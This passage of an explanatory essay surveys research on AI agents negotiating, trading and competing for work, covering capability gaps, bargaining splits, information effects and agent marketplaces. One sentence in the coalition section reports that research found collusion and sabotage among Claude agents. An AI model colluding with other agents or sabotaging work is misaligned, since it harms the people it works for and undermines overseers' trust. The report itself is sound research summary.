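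The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Whether models or instructions matter more depends on how much each varies. Anthropic compared models from the top and bottom of its range but tested only two attitudes towards the other traders. Hundreds of competitors trying to win would write a much wider range of instructions. Ruthlessness also meant something different in the two experiments. In Project Swap, it concerned whose interests the agent pursued, whereas warmth is a manner of speaking, so an agent can be warm while ruthlessly pursuing its principal's interests.

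If people can't judge their own agents, someone else may have to. According to Realtid, the Project Swap researchers note that a US stockbroker must pass a licensing exam and look for the best available price. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

### Stronger agents enlarge the gains and take more of them

We can't tell from two models made by one company what happens as the gap in capability widens. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had more than 30 models play over 5,000 games. In each game, up to ten agents had to divide items, negotiate a treaty or decide together how to spend a shared budget.

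As the agents became more capable, they achieved more together, and the stronger ones also extracted more from the weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues place the point where fair play turns into exploitation already within the capability range of current frontier models.

A weaker agent can lose even when there is more to share. Suppose two weak agents make $60 together and take $30 each. A stronger agent then replaces one of them, and the total rises to $80.

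| Weaker agent's share of $80 | Weaker agent gets | Change from $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 | +$10 |
| 40% | $32 | +$2 |
| 30% | $24 | −$6 |

The weaker agent is better off as long as it keeps more than 37.5% of the total. Below that, the stronger agent takes all the extra gains and some of what the weaker one had before. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

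Gaps in capability destabilised treaty bargaining less than they destabilised the other two games. If this holds in other settings, the rules of a negotiation could protect people whose agents are not capable enough to do so.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents more computing power to think during the game, but this didn't reliably lead to better deals. A person with a weak agent therefore can't count on making up for its weakness by paying for more thinking time.

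### When the provider matters more than capability

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agree that more capable agents create more value, but don't agree that these agents always get more of it. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew the demand for the product.

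The weakest models obtained 91.0% of the largest possible joint profit, and the strongest obtained 98.9%. The weakest also accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% of negotiations between mid-tier models and none between the strongest. A firm that uses a cheap model for purchasing would therefore be wise to have a simple program check each contract for a loss before the agent signs it.

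Liang and Xu then looked at how the buyer and seller divided the profit. In the following results, the same model played both roles, so neither side was more capable.

| Provider of the model | Buyer's average share | Range across the provider's models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% |
| Google (Gemini) | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70% | 53–91% |

A buyer's share of 70% could mean that Qwen is tough when it buys or soft when it sells. Negotiations between the providers' best models suggest that it is soft when it sells. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the others' models, which made it the weakest seller of the three even though it is highly capable. Google's best model took 67% as a buyer and kept 48% as a seller.

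Among models from the same provider, the stronger one still did better. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two models from the same provider typically moved the split by about 17 percentage points. Swapping them between two providers' best models moved it by 7 to 18 points.

These results are compatible with Project Deal, in which Anthropic compared two of its own models, because Liang and Xu also found that capability helps when both models come from the same company. We can't infer from Anthropic's result how Opus would fare against another company's model that is weaker but a stubborn seller, and Liang and Xu didn't test any Claude models.

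Results seem to differ between providers partly because companies train their models to talk in different ways. When Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while two of Google's models shifted in favour of sellers. A provider could presumably change how its models talk in its next release, so the ranking of providers may not last long.

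### Telling an agent to be patient

How patient each agent was instructed to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu's experiment created. Bargaining theory predicts that patience matters a great deal, but it assumes that a bargainer's patience is a fact about its situation, whereas a principal can choose how patient to make an AI agent.

In Rubinstein's model, if both agents value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents, the agent that makes the first offer keeps about 53% of the money. If its principal tells it to bargain as though it valued that dollar at 99 cents, and the other agent believes it does, it keeps about 92%, like the more patient agent in the earlier example. But if the other agent's principal does the same, the split is roughly even again.

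Patience helps an agent only if the other side believes the agent is patient. In the experiment, both agents knew each other's patience from their instructions, but in a real negotiation any agent could claim to be patient. Greater patience also isn't always better. Liang and Xu found that the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. And if a principal needs the goods by Friday, she bears the consequences when her agent acts as though she can wait.

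The 90% figure describes this experiment and isn't a general law. Patience would have explained less of the variation if Liang and Xu had tested a narrower range of it. The figure also leaves out any variation that their design didn't deliberately create.

Even so, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers, and this delay reduced the achievable surplus by between 21% and 34%. Two AI agents can complete three rounds in seconds, though, so the real loss would usually be far smaller. Liang and Xu treat the estimated loss as a stress test. Delay would matter more if a person had to approve every offer.

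### When exact information wastes the gains

An agent needs to know things about its principal that the other side shouldn't know. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. Her agent must know the higher figure to avoid losing a good deal, but a seller who knew it would have little reason to accept $500.

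One study tested how the *total* gains change when AI agents know more about each other. In the simplest version, two agents trade two kinds of goods without money. Each agent knows its own values and, depending on the condition, either nothing about the other's values, which good the other prefers, or exactly how much the other values each good.

Knowing each other's exact values can reduce the total value that agents get from a trade, because it helps an agent see how much it can demand before the other refuses. In an invented example, agent A has two apples and agent B has two pears. An apple is worth $1 to A and $4 to B, and a pear is worth $4 to A and $1.50 to B.

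| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two apples for two pears | $6 | $5 | $11 |
| One apple for two pears | $7 | $1 | $8 |

Once A knows that B prefers apples, it can work out that both gain from swapping everything. If A also knows the exact values, it knows that B would still gain $1 from giving up two pears for one apple. Compared with the full swap, this trade gives A $1 more and B $4 less. The total gain is smaller because, without money, A can increase its share only by keeping an apple that B values more than A does. With money, A could swap everything and charge B $4, which would leave B with the same $1 gain but raise A's gain to $10.

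Erdogan and colleagues first let each model trade with a copy of itself. The figures are percentages of the largest possible total gain.

| Model | Each agent knows what the other prefers | Each agent knows the other's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The first two models already found nearly the best trade from the other side's preferences, so exact values could hardly improve their trades. The other two had been missing good trades, and exact values helped them find more. This may also explain why exact values helped more with ten kinds of goods, when the best trade was harder to find. In that case, they raised the total for nine of the ten models and left it almost unchanged for GPT-6 Sol.

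Agents with more information tried more often to take a larger share. In markets where agent B had more room to do this, GPT-6 Sol's use of counteroffers that helped the agent making them but reduced the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B gained about 11 percentage points of the maximum total, and A lost 22.5.

The damage was greatest in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time and couldn't change it. Suppose an item costs a seller $60 and is worth $100 to a buyer. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for $70 and the buyer might bid $90, and they trade. If both know, the seller might ask for $95 and the buyer might bid $65, and they miss a deal that would have gained them $40 in total. When Erdogan and colleagues revealed everyone's exact values, Claude Opus 5.5's total gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, and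 Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Sonnet 5's fell by less than two percentage points.

When two agents haggled over the price of a single item, exact information could lead to more deals but less equal ones. When copies of Grok 4.7 could exchange up to six messages, exact information raised their agreement rate from 80% to 100% but lowered their equality score from 0.89 to 0.17, which is like going from a 67–33 split to a 96–4 split. The agent that spoke first got the larger share. It could also make the last offer, because the sixth message could only accept or reject, so it could make the other agent choose between a few cents and nothing.

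Four of the models also negotiated with each other. In auctions, exact information reduced the total gains for all six pairs of models, by between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points. In trade, the effect depended on the pair. Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 together gained between 10.8 and 23.8 points, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash together lost 9.6 points when one side had more room to take advantage of the other. These are joint results, so they don't show which model in each pair did better.

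Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator tasked with proposing the trade with the highest total gain that both agents would accept. The result was nearly the best possible, in the same markets where direct negotiation did better with less information. A mediator could therefore help people with weaker agents if it is neutral, which a shop's own mediator might not be.

### Good at bargaining, or good in general?

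The experiments' results also differ because the experiments measure capability differently. Anthropic compared two sizes of one company's models. Liang and Xu grouped models by their place in the provider's range. Zhang and colleagues used Elo ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of these votes. But people vote for answers they find helpful, and a helpful model may be worse at holding out for a higher price.

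A small model can become a very good negotiator with the right training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, that learned to bargain by trial and error with profit as its reward. It obtained more than twice the surplus of much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning. Being better at most tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will have a stronger bargaining position. A firm that negotiates thousands of contracts might do better with a small model trained to negotiate than with the most capable model on the market.

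A high agreement rate also doesn't show that an agent bargains well. An agent that accepts almost any offer will look very reliable to a principal who only counts signed contracts. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, at 99.9%, but scored only 0.52 for the surplus it obtained. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.69, the best among the models that agreed at least 97% of the time.

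Understanding the other side is another separate skill. Grok 4.20 was the best of the 13 at working out what kind of opponent it faced, but its profits were only average. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found the same gap in negotiations over several issues. The agents could usually state what the other side wanted, but they didn't use this to trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. They mostly accommodated the other side a little at a time, and the opening offers strongly influenced the outcome.

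In TERMS-Bench, every model obtained less surplus when the other side's behaviour revealed useful clues. This seems to contradict Erdogan and colleagues, whose agents often became greedier when they knew more, but the information was different. An agent can calculate directly with an exact value given in its instructions, but it has to interpret a clue from a conversation first. A friendly, open opponent might also make an agent more generous.

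### Who gets a partner?

In most of these negotiations, the two sides could deal only with each other. In markets with more agents, the strong ones can also choose whom to work with. The agents in Project Deal could trade with anyone. The weaker ones were not shut out, but they made about two fewer deals each and got worse prices in the deals they made.

A trade is still much simpler than a coalition, where several agents have to agree on who belongs and how to share what they earn together. The games of Zhang and colleagues are closer to coalition bargaining because up to ten agents negotiate at once. They found that stronger agents extract more from weaker ones, but this concerns only how much each agent gets, and a weaker agent can also lose by being left out of a coalition.

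Suppose that any two of three agents can earn $60 together, and the third gets nothing. One agent is a stronger AI and the other two are weaker, but all three are equally useful as partners, so the Shapley value gives each of them $20. If a weaker agent averages only $15 over many rounds, there are at least two possible reasons. It might get an equal $30 each time it is in the winning pair, but be in only half of the winning pairs because everyone prefers the stronger AI. Or it might be in two-thirds of the winning pairs, as often as the others, but get only $15 whenever its partner is the stronger AI. The distinction matters because the agent needs to become a more attractive partner in the first case and a better negotiator in the second.

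Today's agents may not be very good at forming coalitions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with clear inputs and outputs. They struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, as coalition members must. But they don't always fail to cooperate, since the same research found cases of collusion, as well as sabotage, among Claude agents.

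### Agents with nothing to lose

All of these agents followed someone's instructions. Erdogan and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own gains, and Liang and Xu set their agents' patience in the prompts. Hard bargaining by such an agent is evidence of how well it carries out a task, but not of whether an AI with interests of its own would exploit weaker agents or prefer to work with them.

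Principals can also limit how much their agent loses to a stronger one. According to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, the bank BNY and Microsoft had two AI agents negotiate the price of a US government bond. Microsoft set limits on the deals its agent could accept, BNY controlled what the agents could do and whom they could deal with, and people approved the result. In Project Deal, by contrast, nobody could step in before an agent closed a bad deal.

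One agent in Project Deal did buy something for itself. An employee named Mikaela told her agent it could spend up to $5 on a gift it chose for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic keeps in the office on Claude's behalf. Even this purchase began with an instruction, and the agent would have lost nothing if the seller had refused.

The weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiment could keep accepting loss-making contracts because the losses were imaginary. A future agent that paid for its own hardware out of its income would have to learn to refuse bad offers, or it would run out of money and shut down. The weaker agents that remained might then be much harder to exploit than the ones in today's experiments, though there might also be fewer of them.

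## Do stronger AI systems employ weaker ones today, or replace them?

Stronger AI systems today both replace weaker ones and work alongside them. When a stronger model appears at the same price as an older one, many customers switch within weeks. But much cheaper models keep a large share of the work, because many tasks don't need anything better. Some systems also use a weaker and a stronger model on the same task, which early tests suggest can save money. In all these cases, people or firms choose the models or write the rules that software uses to choose them, so the evidence is about the economics of hiring and replacement. It doesn't show whether an AI would prefer to work with weaker partners or do without them.

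### Cheap workers with an expensive adviser

In a common design, a large model breaks a job into parts and hands them to smaller models. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes the reverse, in which a cheaper model does the whole job and consults Opus when it reaches a decision it can't handle. Opus reads the work so far and sends back a plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long, and the cheaper model carries on. The cheaper model decides when to ask, but the developer can cap the number of consultations.

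On a test of programming in nine languages, Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, scored 2.7 percentage points higher with Opus as its adviser than alone, and each task cost 11.9% less. Part of the saving may come from Sonnet using extra tokens for thinking only when it worked alone. But the pair also scored higher and cost less than Sonnet alone in two other tests, where thinking was off in every run.

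Haiku, the smallest model, gained more. With Opus as adviser, its score on a test of finding obscure facts on the web rose from 19.7% to 41.2%. That was 29% below Sonnet's score, which implies about 58% for Sonnet, but each task cost 85% less. If Sonnet costs $1 per question, 100 questions cost $100 and produce about 58 right answers, while Haiku and its adviser cost $15 and produce about 41. Sonnet's 17 extra right answers cost about $5 each, so Sonnet is the better buy only if a right answer is worth more than $5.

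Tests by Anthropic, which sells all three models, show that an adviser can make a cheap model better value. But Anthropic published no score for Opus alone, so the tests don't support the claim that the pair comes close to Opus. Anthropic recommends that developers compare the pair with Opus alone on their own tasks.

The strong model's advice is short, but the model has to read the work before it can comment, and that reading costs money. In an invented example, a job costs $2 if the strong model does it and $0.40 if the weak one does. The strong model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes. If it reads 30,000 tokens and writes 600 each time it is consulted, a consultation costs $0.165, of which $0.15 is for reading.

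| Who does the job | Cost |
|---|---|
| Weak model alone | $0.40 |
| Weak model, two consultations | $0.73 |
| Weak model, nine consultations | about $1.89 |
| Weak model, ten consultations | $2.05 |
| Strong model alone | $2.00 |

Delegation is therefore worthwhile when the models differ a lot in price, the weak one can do most of the job alone, and the strong one can understand the problem without reading much. That reading is a version of the briefing cost that made some deals unprofitable in the example with designs and checks.

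The weak model also has to recognise when it needs help. *MarketBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as bidders for work, concludes that current agents estimate their own abilities and costs poorly. Giving an agent a short summary of its past performance improved its estimates, but they were still far from accurate.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $10. One agent asks for $2 and claims a 90% chance of success, though its real chance is 50%. Another asks for $3 and correctly claims 80%. By their claims, the first agent offers an expected gain of $7 and the second $5, but the first agent's real expected gain is only $3. *MarketBench* therefore predicts that markets for AI agents will need a central system that scores each bid partly by how much the buyer can trust it, as advertising auctions weigh a bid by the relevance of the advert.

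A market can still be a good way to assign work. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents bid for each step of a task. On maths problems, the auctions produced more accurate answers than when a model assigned the steps, at a comparable cost. In the paper's other test, on news research, all the agents ran on the same small model and differed only in their instructions and the data they could read. So agents can have reason to trade even when none is more capable than the others.

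### An economy of minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Harvard, MIT and other institutions, describes a more elaborate economy of this kind, in which groups of agents compete for the right to take the next step in a task. Each agent has a fixed bid, a balance of virtual money, and instructions for when to bid and what to do if it wins. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collects the reward for solving the task.

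Suppose a planner bids 2, a worker bids 5 and a checker bids 7, and a solved task earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives if the task succeeds | Profit if it succeeds | Profit if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2, to the system | 5, from the worker | +3 | +3 |
| Worker | 5, to the planner | 7, from the checker | +2 | +2 |
| Checker | 7, to the worker | 10, as the reward | +3 | −7 |

At first, only the checker loses money when the task fails. But if failures bankrupt the checker and no other agent takes over from the worker, the worker pays 5 and gets nothing. Losses therefore move back along the chain towards the agent that caused the problem, and agents that do useful early work earn money without anyone judging that work directly.

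Agents also pay rent periodically, and the system replaces any that run out of money with altered versions of rich agents or corrected versions of failed ones. A newcomer bids slightly more than its highest-bidding rival, so it gets at least one chance to act. Successive newcomers can outbid a profitable agent until almost no profit is left, much as rival copies pushed down the price of checking insurance claims.

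The results are mixed on whether groups of limited agents beat stronger agents working alone, although Qi and colleagues and the Kempner Institute at Harvard, where some of them work, report that the groups do.

| Task | Group's average score | Group's best score | Score of agents with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, using Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
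| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best |

In maths, the group beat the single agent only in its best run and did worse on average. The financial and scientific tests had 20 questions each, so the best scientific score of 20% means four right answers, against one for the alternative. The group's chip designs were also modestly better than a single agent's, scoring 39.3 against 43.1 on a measure of energy use and delay, where lower is better.

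The single agents were also "stronger" only in a narrow sense. They mostly ran on the same model as the group, but could use every tool or write longer answers. For example, each agent in the financial group had only one tool, and those in the maths group could write at most 256 tokens at a time. The experiments therefore show that good organisation can make up for restrictions on individual agents, but not that a group of weak models can replace a strong one.

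These results also don't show that a group achieves more with the same computing power. Each agent calls the model even to decide whether to step forward, so a large group may need many short calls before any agent acts. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports groups of 10 to 17 agents. The team still plans to compare three uses of an equal computing budget: training a stronger model, giving a single model more computation per problem, and dividing the work among more agents.

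The groups succeeded largely by replacing agents that didn't work, which mattered more than the auctions. In financial research, removing the auctions lowered the average score from 52.5% to 48.0%, a difference of less than one question in 20. When the researchers stopped the system from introducing corrected versions of failed agents, the average fell to 26.0%, well below the single agent's 45.0%.

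More capable agents didn't always take over. Qi and colleagues added a generalist with all four tools to the financial group. The number of generalists rose briefly, then fell back to one, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers think the generalist's instructions gave it too many duties to do any of them well. But it ran on the same model as the specialists, so we can't tell whether a specialist would survive competition from a much better model.

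The opposite happened in the scientific group. One family of calculation agents gradually acquired instructions to check its own work, and the system relied less on separate checkers and literature experts. Descendants of a single agent were responsible for nine of the eleven successful training tasks. So an improving agent can replace other agents by learning to do their work, even in an economy designed to reward specialists.

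### Which agents win work in a simulated job market?

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026), agents seek work from outside clients, as freelancers do on Upwork or Fiverr. In each of 100 rounds, an agent can either bid for jobs or train. Each agent has a public reputation based on its recent work and on tests after training, but its true skill is hidden from everyone.

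Clients weigh reputation against price. If q is an agent's reputation, from 0 to 1, and x is its price as a share of the client's budget, the standard version scores it as

score = q^0.6 / x^0.4.

For example, if an agent with a reputation of 0.8 bids a client's full $10 budget, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 must bid less than about $6.50 to score higher. A small random variation represents clients' other preferences.

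Eight language models competed in this market, along with two programs that followed fixed rules. In the main experiments, the simulation calculated the quality of the work from each agent's training instead of having the models do the jobs, so the results measure how well the models ran a business, not how good they were at the work.

| Agent | Share of the market | Average winning bid, as a share of the budget | Rounds spent training |
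|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 13.0% |
| Fixed rule, specialist | 7.1% | 91% | 20.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 0% |

In a simulated market, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, won a slightly larger share than OpenAI's flagship model at the time by charging much less. That strategy might work less well in reality, because the simulation leaves out computing costs, which a very low bid might not cover.

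Chiu and colleagues identified three abilities that correlated with higher income: judging one's own competitiveness, working out what rivals were doing, and planning several rounds ahead. The correlation could exist simply because better models have all three, so the researchers gave some copies of GPT-5 a prompt that made them consider each of these before acting. Those copies won 14.3% of the market, while copies with two standard prompts won 9.7% and 9.3%. Self-assessment helped most. Agents whose prompt included it averaged 14.8%, and those without it averaged 10.2%.

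*MarketBench* similarly found that poor self-knowledge makes agents bad bidders. The advantage is partly relative, though, because agents couldn't all gain market share if they all had the better prompt.

The platform's rules also changed the agents' pay. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut each other, and late in the simulation the average winning bid was 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% when prices were secret. Agents who could see prices also trained less in the main experiment. Paying agents according to the quality of their work, rather than a flat fee, raised the clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale.

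### How a reputation could win the whole market

If ten clients all want the best-rated human freelancer, nine have to hire somebody else, which gives other freelancers a chance to earn good reviews. A successful AI agent can take all ten jobs at once. Its rivals then get no work to prove themselves on, so clients have even less reason to try them next time. Chiu and colleagues warn that one agent could dominate the market this way.

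Their simulation supports part of this argument. When each agent could take more jobs at once, more of the work went to those with the best reputations. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets nearly everything, was 0.70 in a market with one type of job and 0.24 in a market with 64 types and a separate reputation for each. The agents acted at random, so the concentration came from the market's rules rather than from strategy.

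A platform could limit the problem by giving less established agents a better chance of being matched with a client. Clients could also rely less on reputation if they could check the work directly, for example by testing code. Chiu and colleagues expect this to push agents to compete on price alone, which could lower their pay further.

### What customers do when a better model appears

Leads in the market for AI models have so far been short. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. On OpenRouter, the leading model typically stayed on top for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. But OpenRouter's customers are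 disproportionately young software companies, which may switch models more readily than a bank or hospital.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of a new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, customers left Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while other companies' models lost little usage. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon overtook the other models in the comparison without visibly reducing demand for any of them. It seems to have made new uses affordable rather than replacing other models in existing ones.

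Prices help explain why newer versions of Claude Sonnet replaced older ones. Demirer and colleagues found that companies often launch a new version at about the price of the old one, and rarely change the price of a closed model after its release. In that case, the older model has no price advantage. In theory, a weaker seller can keep its customers by cutting its price, but here the same company owns both models and may have no reason to let them compete.

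Weaker models remain in use where they are much cheaper and the task is easy enough. On OpenRouter, programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people used far less capable ones for translation and role-play. Across all uses, models well below the best processed at least 90% of the text. Sharp and colleagues likewise expect that a "good-enough" tier may be adequate for most routine uses of AI agents if the benefits of extra capability taper off.

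The standard for a good enough model keeps rising, though. The median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, according to a passage from the study's later journal version that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. As prices fell, customers spent much of the savings on better models. They may therefore use a weak model only until a better one becomes just as cheap.

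Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores but processed less than 30% of the text on OpenRouter, so price alone doesn't explain which models customers choose. Speed may matter, since some companies that host an open-weight model take more than five times as long to respond as the fastest host of the same model. Customers may also value qualities that standard tests don't measure.

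It is harder to measure how much habit keeps customers on older models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the older DeepSeek V3 and R1 together received 32% of requests to the open-weight models it compared, while the newer V3.2 received about 25%. Customers may be slow to switch, or the older models may have been losing customers quickly from a much higher starting point. Distinguishing these explanations would require data that follow customers before and after a release, as the paper acknowledges.

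Most firms don't seem to combine strong and weak models the way Anthropic's adviser tool does. In the Azure data, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms sent over 90% of their work to a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing tasks between strong and weak models. The data end in June 2025, before Anthropic released the tool, and cover only the models Azure offered.
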